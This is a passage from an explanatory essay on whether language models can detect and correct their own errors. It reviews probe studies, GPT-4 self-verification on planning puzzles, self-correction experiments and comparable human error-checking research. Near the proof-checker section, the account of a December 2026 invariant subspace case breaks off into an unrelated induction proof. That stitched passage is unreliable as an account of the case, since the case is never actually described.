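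On this view, a model recalls when it answers and does something closer to recognition afterwards. The words "capital" and "Australia" may bring up Sydney because Sydney appears so often in text about Australia. When the model then processes "Sydney" as input, it can also use what it learned about Sydney in training. It might associate Sydney with the state of New South Wales, and the national parliament with somewhere else. In the invented example, where Sydney first led by 0.48 to 0.45, the model's activations might now favour Canberra by 0.60 to 0.33. Under greedy decoding, Sydney had to lead when the model answered, but it need not lead in this later evaluation.

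The experiments fit this account but don't test it directly. They show that after answering, the model has an assessment that can differ from the original ratings, but not which associations that assessment draws on or whether recognition is a good description of how the model forms it. If the weights also associate Sydney with being the capital, the second evaluation will repeat the error. Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, which suggests that this happens often.

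In an easier test, the study had Gemma judge wrong answers that GPT-4o had made up for 1,929 of the questions. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones, and 2% of those unrelated to the question. This shows that its verdicts respond to how well an answer fits, but it is weak evidence against Argument A. Gemma knew the right answer to most of these questions, so its original ratings would also have counted against the made-up answers.

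### From one task or model to another

Trivia answers of one to three tokens are a narrow test, and Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed only the "neither" cases, because Gemma almost always endorsed its answers in the others. It rejected 66% of its wrong answers in these cases but also 45% of its right ones, so its check was much less useful than on trivia. A probe could still predict Gemma's verdicts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.868, even though the verdicts themselves were unreliable.

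If Gemma had one general signal of error, a probe trained on either task should work on the other. The probe trained on the language task predicted verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934, but the probe trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the language task. Neither probe was much better than chance on the other task at predicting which changes to wrong answers would succeed. People may differ from Gemma here, since *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* reports a common signal for judgements about sights and sounds.

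A more elaborate classifier can extract more information about whether an answer is right. Ghasemabadi and Niu (*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, 2025) built Gnosis, a small network of about five million weights that takes as input another model's activations and attention patterns over a whole response. They left the other model unchanged and trained Gnosis on that model's answers to mathematics and trivia questions, each labelled right or wrong. The table compares Gnosis's AUROC with that of average token probability on new trivia questions and on academic questions of a kind Gnosis had not been trained on.

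| Model | Trivia: token probability | Trivia: Gnosis | Academic: token probability | Academic: Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Gnosis beat average token probability in every comparison, so these models' activations contain information about correctness that the average does not. For the three Qwen models, its advantage was much smaller on the academic questions, which suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to its training tasks. On mathematics, its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96.

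Two other results make Gnosis look less like a detector of errors in a finished answer. It was nearly as accurate after 40% of a response as after all of it, so it must be relying largely on signs that the model is struggling or that the question is hard. And a version trained on Qwen3 1.7B judged mathematics answers from the 4B Thinking model with an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.96 for the version trained on the 4B model itself. Much of the signal is therefore not specific to the model that gave the answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu report that Gnosis transfers less well between models with different styles of response, such as reasoning models and ordinary chat models, and that it can't serve as a judge for every model.

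Gnosis is also a separate network, trained on its own labels. Its success shows that someone with access to a model's activations can find many of the model's errors, but the model itself might not use the same information.

### Whether models act on their confidence

One way to test for a separate signal is to let a model decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first measured token probabilities and stated confidence, then asked the questions again with a fifth option for declining. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. However, stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right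 less well than token probability did.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma by adding a pattern to its activations just before it answered. A pattern for high confidence made it decline less often, and the opposite pattern made it decline more often. However, they had built the pattern by comparing two groups of questions. In one group, Gemma strongly preferred giving its best answer over declining, and in the other it had little preference. The pattern may therefore include a tendency to answer as well as confidence in the answer. The steering also happened before there was an answer to evaluate, so it can't show that the model uses the later assessment at the line break.

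Models seem to make only limited use of their confidence on less direct tasks. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results they could see. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman compared each decision with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, and controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many models did better than chance, and newer ones tended to do better than older ones. But across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

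This is partly because the models' confidence only weakly predicted whether they were right. When Ackerman replaced a model's earlier correctness with the spread of its earlier token probabilities, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. The models also used misleading cues. For example, several passed on more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

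In Ackerman's other game, a model faces a question it has answered before. Ackerman tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, which is not always true, and asks for a different answer without showing it the earlier one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and then avoid saying it. After Ackerman allowed for changes caused by the new prompt alone, the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. When models did change their answers, most tended to choose the option they had originally rated second. This takes some access to the ratings but no separate evaluation, so even a first-order system could do it.

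## What re-checking a calculation involves, for a person and for a model

Argument A contrasts a model with a person who can find an error by re-doing a sum. A person can re-do a sum in several ways, and the errors they can find depend greatly on which way they use.

### Four ways to check a subtraction

Suppose someone works out 84 − 37 and gets 47. They could check the answer in four ways:

1. Repeat the same steps, column by column.
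2. Take another route, such as adding 47 and 37 to see whether the total is 84.
3. Estimate the size. The answer should be somewhere near 80 − 40 = 40.
4. Use a calculator.

Suppose a child calculating 84 − 37 always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger one. In the units column, the child works out 7 − 4 instead of borrowing, and gets 53. Repeating the same steps gives 53 again, however careful the child is. Adding 53 and 37 shows the error, because the result is 90 instead of 84. An estimate of 40 might not make the child doubt 53, but it would rule out 121, the result of adding instead of subtracting. A calculator would show both errors if the child typed the numbers correctly.

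If the child copied the question wrongly, and it was really 94 − 37, none of these methods will reveal the mistake. They all start from the copied numbers, so 47 will pass every check.

A check can be accurate in general and still be useless. Suppose the child does 100 subtractions, of which 10 need borrowing, and gets those 10 wrong. Repeating the work produces the same 100 answers. As a way of subtracting, the repeat is 90% accurate, but as a check it approves every error. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, and a check approves all of those and a share $q$ of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved answer is right is

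$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

For the child's repeat, $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 1, so the chance stays at 0.90. A check with a $q$ of 0.1 would raise it to 0.99. A check's usefulness depends on how often it fails when the first answer is already wrong, which its overall accuracy may not show.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a check that adds nothing. A person tries to confirm a remembered train time by calling to mind the page of the timetable. If nothing can test the remembered page, it cannot confirm the time. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012) quotes the underlying principle that justification "consists in appealing to something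 independent".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns against reading Wittgenstein's newspaper passage as a point about unreliable memory. His target is the idea of a language that only one person could ever understand, and he doubts that such a person would have given its words any meaning to remember. Arithmetic is different, because 84 − 37 has an answer whatever anyone remembers. The newspaper image can therefore illustrate re-checking a sum, but Wittgenstein's argument does not apply to it.

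Repeating a calculation can catch a slip that is unlikely to happen twice in the same place. In the same way, checking a newspaper against a second copy can reveal a smudge or a misprint in the first, but not a false report.

In an experiment reported in *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011), 195 students entered 30 sheets of data. Some typed everything once, some typed it once and then looked it over, and some typed it twice, which exposes an error wherever the two versions differ. Looking the data over was not significantly better than not checking, and it left about 30 times as many errors as typing everything twice. Typing twice is the most mechanical kind of repetition, but it worked well because most typing errors are random slips, unlike the errors of the child who didn't know how to borrow, which repetition would not have caught.

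### How often people catch their own errors

People who re-check their own calculations miss many of their errors. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to make a small spreadsheet for a bid to build a wall, combining wages, materials and a profit margin. Most of them rated the problem as easy, but 27 of the spreadsheets contained an error. Of the 30 errors, 11 came from forgetting that each crew had two workers.

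Panko then gave most of the students 20 minutes of instruction in finding errors and asked them to check their own spreadsheets, without saying whether they contained errors. Of the 19 who re-checked a wrong spreadsheet, three corrected it and 12 changed nothing. None of the students with a correct spreadsheet changed it. Panko had expected poor results, reasoning that the frame of mind that leads people to make an error may also keep them from noticing it later.

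So the students left about 63% of the wrong spreadsheets unchanged when they checked them. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma judge its own trivia answers, it accepted 68% of the wrong ones. The tasks are too different to rank people against models, and a student may have had doubts without changing anything. But people who re-check their own work clearly don't find errors as reliably as Argument A assumes.

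Adding more people helps less than it would if they missed errors independently. In a later experiment, Panko (1999, *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, which reported 83%. The meetings only pooled what the members had already found and turned up no new errors. If each member had missed 37% of the errors independently, all three would have missed only $0.37^3$, or 5%, and the group would have found 95%. The groups found fewer because their members tended to miss the same errors.

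Calculators avoid many human errors, but people have to notice when the result makes no sense. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15% to the answers to two problems. For 1994 − 1942, it showed 60 instead of 52. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they entered the calculation again or overrode the result. Only 20 of the 94 who used the calculator for this problem did so, and only 8 of 109 did on a harder problem that involved dividing 6,766 by 12. Students with a better grasp of numbers were more likely to become suspicious. A rough estimate would have exposed at least the first error, but according to earlier research the paper cites, students almost never estimate before they calculate.

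### A model's versions of these checks

A language model has a counterpart to each way of checking a subtraction:

| Check | A model's version | Errors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the steps | Answering the same question again | Errors the model makes every time |
| Another route | Adding 47 and 37, or answering a reworded question | Errors in anything both routes depend on |
| Estimating the size | Working out a rough answer, or judging whether the answer looks plausible | Small slips |
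| Using a calculator | Running a program | Errors in what the program calculates |

Under greedy decoding, asking a model the same question again gives no new evidence that its answer is right, because the same prompt and weights lead to the same computation and the same answer. Random sampling introduces some variation, which can expose an unstable answer but not a self-consistent error, one that the model repeats in every sample.

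Checking a subtraction by adding gives the model a different input. If it has answered 47 for 84 − 37, the question "What is 47 + 37?" leads to different activations and draws on what the model has learned about addition. The weights are the same, but a person also uses the same brain for both calculations. Whether both methods fail depends on the error. A model that can add but not borrow might answer 53, but it would catch the mistake because 53 + 37 is 90. If the problem were 94 − 37 and the model had misread 94 as 84, it would accept 47 by either method.

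Asking a model whether an answer is correct does not determine how the model checks it. The model might redo the sum, or it might use a method that takes much less computation.

### Small models that add correctly and approve a wrong sum

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined what four small models do when they check an addition. Each prompt gave a simple problem, such as Jane having 5 apples and buying 8 more, and then a worked solution. It ended with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next token was its verdict, such as "valid" or "invalid".

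A correct solution would read "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In some prompts, the researchers put an error only in the sum (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples). In others, they put the same wrong number in both the sum and the conclusion (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples). To score a point, a model had to reject the wrong solution and accept the correct version. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that accepted everything would score zero.

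| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in the sum and the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.53% | 12.39% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 98.99% | 3.37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.67% | 12.27% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.51% | 40.98% |

When a prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models completed it correctly every time, yet they approved most solutions that gave the same wrong total twice. The mathematical version of Qwen was nearly perfect when the two totals differed but the worst of the four when they matched.

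#### Matching digits

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the connections inside each model that affect its choice between "valid" and "invalid". They used a fast approximation of activation patching, which copies activations between runs. For any one wording of the problem, between about 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's preference. Most of them were in the middle layers, at the point where the model processes the number in the conclusion.

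Some of these connections led to attention heads, components that control how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. The researchers found heads that compare the number in the conclusion with the number in the sum, and called them consistency heads. Qwen-2.5-1.5B processes numbers one digit at a time. When the solution contained 13 and 16, one of its heads linked the two 1s strongly but not the 3 and the 6. The head linked both pairs of digits when both numbers were 13 and also when both were 16, so this kind of check can detect that two numbers differ but not that both are wrong.

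The researchers then ran Qwen on solutions that gave 16 twice, but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a solution in which the numbers differed. The model became much better at rejecting the wrong solutions. The other three models also improved when the researchers changed their consistency heads. This is good evidence that the heads can control the verdict, though the researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by more than three, which made the intervention stronger than anything in a normal run.

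#### A result that arrives too late

The models might still have detected the error if the correct total had been available when they compared the digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained probes to recover that total from the activations at each layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Activations pass from lower layers to higher ones, so a total that first appears in the higher layers cannot affect a comparison in the middle layers at the same token.

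To test this explanation, the researchers took Qwen's activations from layer 22, at the first digit of the total, and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on solutions that gave the same wrong number twice rose from 12% to about 93%, while accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall much. The same kind of change produced large improvements in Qwen-Math and Phi-3 but only a modest one in Llama.

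The order of the layers may not be the whole explanation. The probes also had some success in the middle layers of Phi-3 and Qwen-Math, which were the best and the worst of the four at rejecting these solutions. So a model can have some information about the right total in its middle layers and still not use it.

#### What this means for Argument A

In this experiment, every model rated 13 above 16 after "5 + 8 =", so a check that used those ratings would have rejected 16. The models approved 16 because their check relied on a cruder signal. Premise 2 of Argument A, that a check uses the ratings that produced the answer, is therefore wrong about these models, and their checking is worse than the argument implies.

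The researchers wrote the wrong solutions, and a model using greedy decoding would never have written "5 + 8 = 16" itself, so the results do not show how the models treat their own errors. The problems also covered only sums of two single-digit numbers with a total between 10 and 19, and all four models had fewer than 4 billion weights. Most importantly, the models had to give a verdict without writing any working. Working through the sum in writing would have let them put the right total into the text before comparing it with anything.

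### Why checking is often easier than solving

Checking an answer doesn't always require re-doing the problem, because many solutions are much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. They could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone who already has 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication.

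Answers in the Game of 24 are usually easier to check than to find. A player has to combine four numbers to make 24, using each once. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, most people need a while to find 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), but checking it takes three short steps: 3 ÷ 4 is 0.75, 1 − 0.75 is 0.25, and 6 ÷ 0.25 is 24.

On problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, a model could fail at the search and still detect its error. The check would be a different task from the search, so there would be little reason to expect both to fail together. For this reason, many researchers expected self-checking to work. Kambhampati's group doubted that the advantage would apply to models that retrieve answers instead of searching for them.

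Stechly and colleagues tested this on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and published the full paper in 2025. GPT-4 had to solve the Game of 24, network-colouring problems, and Blocksworld problems, which involve planning how to restack blocks. The researchers also used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic of the planning problems but disguises the names of the actions and objects.

GPT-4 proposed a solution and then, in a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the original question 15 times and took the most common answer. They also asked it up to 15 times while a conventional program checked each solution and stopped at the first correct one. For each kind of problem, the table shows the share of 100 problems that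 each method solved.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Most common of 15 answers | Program checks up to 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 28% |
| Network colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 42% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 4% | 9% |

Checking its own answers helped GPT-4 only in ordinary Blocksworld. In the other three tasks, it solved fewer problems that way than with a single attempt. Taking the most common of 15 answers made almost no difference. Using the program to check the same number of attempts worked far better, because it could recognise a correct answer that appeared only once.

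Even the program could only approve answers that GPT-4 produced. If each attempt at the Game of 24 had an independent 5% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%, of the puzzles. The actual figure was 28%, because GPT-4 tended to fail on the same puzzles, much as Panko's students missed the same errors.

#### How well GPT-4 judged solutions

The results of the loop mix GPT-4's ability to judge a solution with its ability to produce a better one. The researchers also measured its verdicts separately:

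| Task | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Network colouring | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9% | 0.5% |

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 was much better at checking solutions than at finding them. It solved 5% of the puzzles on the first attempt but correctly judged 87% of proposed solutions. The two figures come from different sets of puzzles, and the ones it had to solve were mostly harder, but the result fits the usual expectation that checking is easier than solving.

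The loop still failed because correct solutions were so rare. Of 100 first attempts, about five would be correct. At the rates in the table, GPT-4 would approve four of those and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones. An approved solution would have a 29% chance of being correct, up from 5% before checking, but most approved solutions would still be wrong.

Results from network colouring support Kambhampati's doubts. Checking a colouring is simple, but GPT-4 rejected nearly all of them, whether or not they were correct. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. When it explained its verdicts, it often described connections that did not exist or got the colours wrong.

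The results from the two versions of Blocksworld are even harder to reconcile with the idea that simple checks are easy for a model. GPT-4 approved 84.5% of correct plans in the ordinary version but only 2.9% in the disguised one, although the logic of the check is identical. Familiar wording evidently mattered far more than the number of steps. The figures for ordinary Blocksworld are less certain, because the paper reports an overall accuracy of 71.8% but its error rates imply about 82%.

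GPT-4 is more than three years old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Bohnet and colleagues later found that self-critique greatly improved a newer model's performance in Blocksworld. The older results are still evidence against the general assumption that a model can check anything that is easy to check.

### What written working changes

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the correct total appeared in a model's higher layers, too late to be compared with the total in the solution. A model can get around this problem by writing out its working. If it writes "5 + 8 = 13" before its verdict, the 13 becomes part of the input and passes through every layer from the bottom. Even an attention head that only matches digits could then compare the 13 with the 16 in the solution and detect the mismatch. The researchers did not test this, but their models always got the sum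 right when they had to complete it, so the working would at least have contained the right number.

Written working can also help with the order of a calculation. People add from right to left because each column may carry a 1 into the next, but a model normally writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate every carry to get that digit right. *1+1=3. Wait, no, 1+1=2*, an informal early test, used the open model GPT-J to add numbers of up to four digits. The prompts contained examples with an initial answer, a comment on whether it looked right, and a second answer. The model's errors on 100 sums were smaller with these prompts than when it answered only once, although it got at most 16% of the sums exactly right. *1+1=3. Wait, no, 1+1=2* suggests that a complete first attempt gives the model some context for correcting the leading digits. The test doesn't show whether this is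 the reason or whether a second attempt simply goes better sometimes.

However, a model can write correct working and still reach the wrong verdict. In another part of the study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 had to evaluate expressions that all equalled 24 and then judge whether each was correct. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it must have rejected some expressions after working out the right value. Like the students with the faulty calculator, it didn't act on the evidence it had.

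### Code and proof checkers

A model that can run code can use a program to check a calculation. To check 84 − 37, it writes a line of code, a computer runs it, and the model receives the result as text. The computer's arithmetic does not depend on the model's weights, so the two are very unlikely to make the same subtraction mistake.

This independence covers only the part of the task that the program performs. Someone who forgets that a crew has two workers will leave the second one out of a program just as they would out of a spreadsheet, and the computer will add up the wrong wages. A model that misreads a question can make the same kind of mistake. It may also write a test that a wrong answer could pass, or misinterpret the output. These problems are unlikely when a program multiplies 83 by 97 and compares the result with 8,051, but few real tasks are so easy to specify.

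Proof checkers extend this approach from calculations to mathematical arguments. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless the checker has a fault, it rejects any proof with a gap, no matter how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it.

A December 2026 case involving the invariant subspace problem shows what this makes possible. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. When a globe spins, for example, every point on the axis stays on the axis and every point in the plane of the equator stays in that plane, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation. For decades, mathematicians did not know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a standard setting for such questions,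 has a closed invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones (the zero vector alone and the whole space).

The first $n$ odd numbers always add up to $n^2$. This is true for $n = 1$, because $1 = 1^2$. If it is true for some $n$, then adding the next odd number, $2n + 1$, gives $n^2 + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)^2$, so it is also true for $n + 1$, and therefore for every later case.

People can check this proof easily, but in a much longer one they may share the author's blind spots or overlook a gap. A proof-checking program checks every step the same way.

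People still have to confirm that the formal theorem expresses the original claim, just as someone re-checking a subtraction has to confirm that they copied it down correctly. If the formal version covered only the first million cases, for instance, the proof checker could approve a valid proof of a much weaker theorem.

### Whether a model that runs a tool is checking itself

In the everyday sense, a person who checks a sum with a calculator is checking their own work. By the same standard, a model is checking its own work if it decides that an answer needs checking, writes a suitable program, and revises the answer based on the result, even though the program supplies the independent evidence.

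In the most successful condition in Stechly and colleagues' experiment, the researchers supplied the checking program and ran it on every answer. GPT-4 had no part in the check, so the result shows how useful an outside check is, not whether GPT-4 could detect its own errors. A model that chooses to test its answer does more, but if it tests every answer out of habit, it does not need any sign that a particular one is doubtful.

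Argument A does not rule out checks of this kind, because the output of a program or a proof checker is not one of the ratings that selected the answer. Finding errors with these tools also doesn't refute the argument's claim about a model on its own, because a model with no internal sign of error could still find many mistakes by running every calculation through a computer. In the same way, someone who can't subtract could use a calculator to find every wrong answer on a page of subtractions.

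## Finding, locating and repairing an error, with and without training

A teacher who puts a cross beside a wrong answer has detected an error. The teacher locates it by circling the line where the working first goes wrong, and repairs it by replacing that line and finishing the calculation. A child who checks a subtraction by adding can find that the answer is wrong without knowing which column is wrong. A child who has never learned to borrow won't be able to correct the error even after finding the column. But a child who made a careless slip can repair it without locating it, by starting again.

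The conclusion of Argument A is that a model cannot detect its own errors. Many of the best-known experiments on self-correction don't measure detection directly. The model answers questions, reviews its answers and answers again, and researchers compare the two scores. The second score also depends on whether the model can fix the errors it finds and on how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

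### Why accuracy can fall although a model detects errors

Suppose a model flags the answers it doubts and revises only those. Its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,d\,r - a\,f\,h,$$

where $a$ is its initial accuracy, $d$ the share of wrong answers it flags, $r$ the share of those it repairs, $f$ the share of right answers it flags, and $h$ the share of those it spoils.

As an invented example, take 1,000 questions with $a = 0.8$, $d = 0.3$, $r = 0.5$, $f = 0.05$ and $h = 1$. The model starts with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. It flags 60 of the wrong answers and repairs 30 of them. It also flags 40 right answers and spoils them all. Accuracy falls by one point:

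$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.03 - 0.04 = -0.01.$$

Yet the model does detect errors, since 60% of the answers it flags are wrong, compared with 20% of all its answers. A person who re-checked only the flagged answers, which are 10% of the total, would find 30% of the errors. So a drop in accuracy after self-correction is not, by itself, evidence for Argument A.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) shows that accuracy rises only if the share of flagged answers that are wrong exceeds $h/(r+h)$. In the example this threshold is 1/1.5, or 67%, so flags that are right 60% of the time lower accuracy. If the model repaired 70% of the errors it flagged, the threshold would fall to 59% and accuracy would rise slightly.

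The effect of self-correction also depends on the model's initial accuracy. With the same abilities but an initial accuracy of 70%, the model would gain a percentage point instead of losing one, because it would have more errors to repair and fewer right answers to change to wrong ones. Self-correction can therefore look worse in a model with higher initial accuracy, even if that model is just as good at correcting itself.

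In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test, Gemma 3 27B's flags were more useful than the invented model's, since it rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. About a third of its repairs succeeded, so the formula gives a gain of about one point even if the model spoiled every right answer it rejected. It actually gained 3.7 points, partly because it also changed some wrong answers it had accepted, which the formula leaves out.

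When a model revises without flagging anything first, researchers can measure only the two overall rates. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) calls them the correction rate $c$, the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the corruption rate $\gamma$, the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. In the invented example, $c$ is 0.15 and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Revision raises accuracy only if accuracy starts below $c/(c+\gamma)$, which is 75% here.

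The same expression gives the limit of repeated revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if a model sees only its latest answer in each round, its chance of being right on a given question approaches a fixed value, whatever its first answer was. If every question had the rates in the example, accuracy would fall from 80% to 79%, then 78.2%, and eventually settle at 75%. More rounds would not help unless the rates improved.

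### What the studies of 2023 and 2024 found

Huang and colleagues re-examined methods that had seemed to produce large gains. The earlier studies had compared each answer with the true one and stopped the loop once the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds with this check, then again with the model deciding for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | True answers decide when to stop | Model decides |
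|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If the true answers determine what gets revised, the model revises every wrong answer and keeps every right one. In the formula, $d$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, so accuracy can't fall. Even guessing would do well under these conditions. The common-sense questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first. A program that replaced each wrong choice with a random untried option, and tried one more if that was also wrong, would fix half of them and reach 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for GPT-3.5 after revision.

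Without the true answers, all four scores fell. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. It changed its answer more often on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

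The wording of that request had a large effect on some models. When Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, was asked to report any serious problems with its answer, its mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. On common-sense questions, the second wording lowered the score more. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a more careful prompt, which tells the critic to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, and to flag an error only if it can name a specific mistake. Such a rule is meant to reduce $f$, but it could also reduce $d$.

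Huang and colleagues made two other criticisms that apply to many later studies. The first is that self-correction uses several responses, so it should be compared with a method that uses the same number. In one test, copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's answers and reached 83.0% with nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The second is that the prompt for the first answer should be as good as the prompt for the revision. On a writing task where an earlier study had reported a large gain, Huang and colleagues moved the full instructions into the first prompt. The first attempt then scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

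#### Repairing an error at a known location

Huang and colleagues blamed the failures on poor judgement of whether an answer was right. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested that explanation by studying finding an error separately from repairing it. They used PaLM 2, a Google model, to write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. They then marked the first wrong step in each solution. People marked four of the five kinds by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly.

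Models did much worse. They had to name the exact step or report that there was no mistake. GPT-4, the best of five models, was correct 52.9% of the time overall. PaLM 2, judging its own solutions, reached 24.7% at best. When models checked each step separately, they found more of the mistakes but also rejected more sound solutions, which raises both $d$ and $f$.

To test repair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 its solution up to the marked step and had it write that step again, with random sampling. They sampled up to eight times, stopping when the step differed from the original, and then let the model finish. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

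| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired: true location | Wrong answers repaired: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

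Supplying the error's location made repair 1.7 to 3.5 times as frequent. The table includes some right answers because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. There were only 45 right answers for most puzzles, so the figures for spoiled answers are based on only a few cases.

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But giving the procedure a mistake's true location also reveals that there is a mistake and that everything before it is sound. Even with all this help, PaLM 2 failed to correct between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers.

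*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) extended the location test to school and competition mathematics. The researchers also gave models the correct solution, because a model that can't solve a problem may fail to find the wrong step for that reason alone. According to the paper's full title, models still can't find the errors "even when allowed to peek into the solution".

By 2024 the published results seemed to contradict each other. A survey that year by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, traced much of the conflict to the design of the experiments. Some were unrealistic because they used correct answers that nobody would have in practice. Others were unfair because they started from weak first answers that a better prompt would have improved.

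After setting these aside, the survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as those whose answers a model can check one part at a time. It also found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and after training on large amounts of data.

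### Later tests without special training

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared self-correction methods on CorrectBench, a benchmark that covers common sense, mathematics and programming. Results varied widely among the methods that used no outside information. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.1% to 81.8%, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. Reflexion, which its developers designed for use with outside tools, lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 67.6% when it ran without them.

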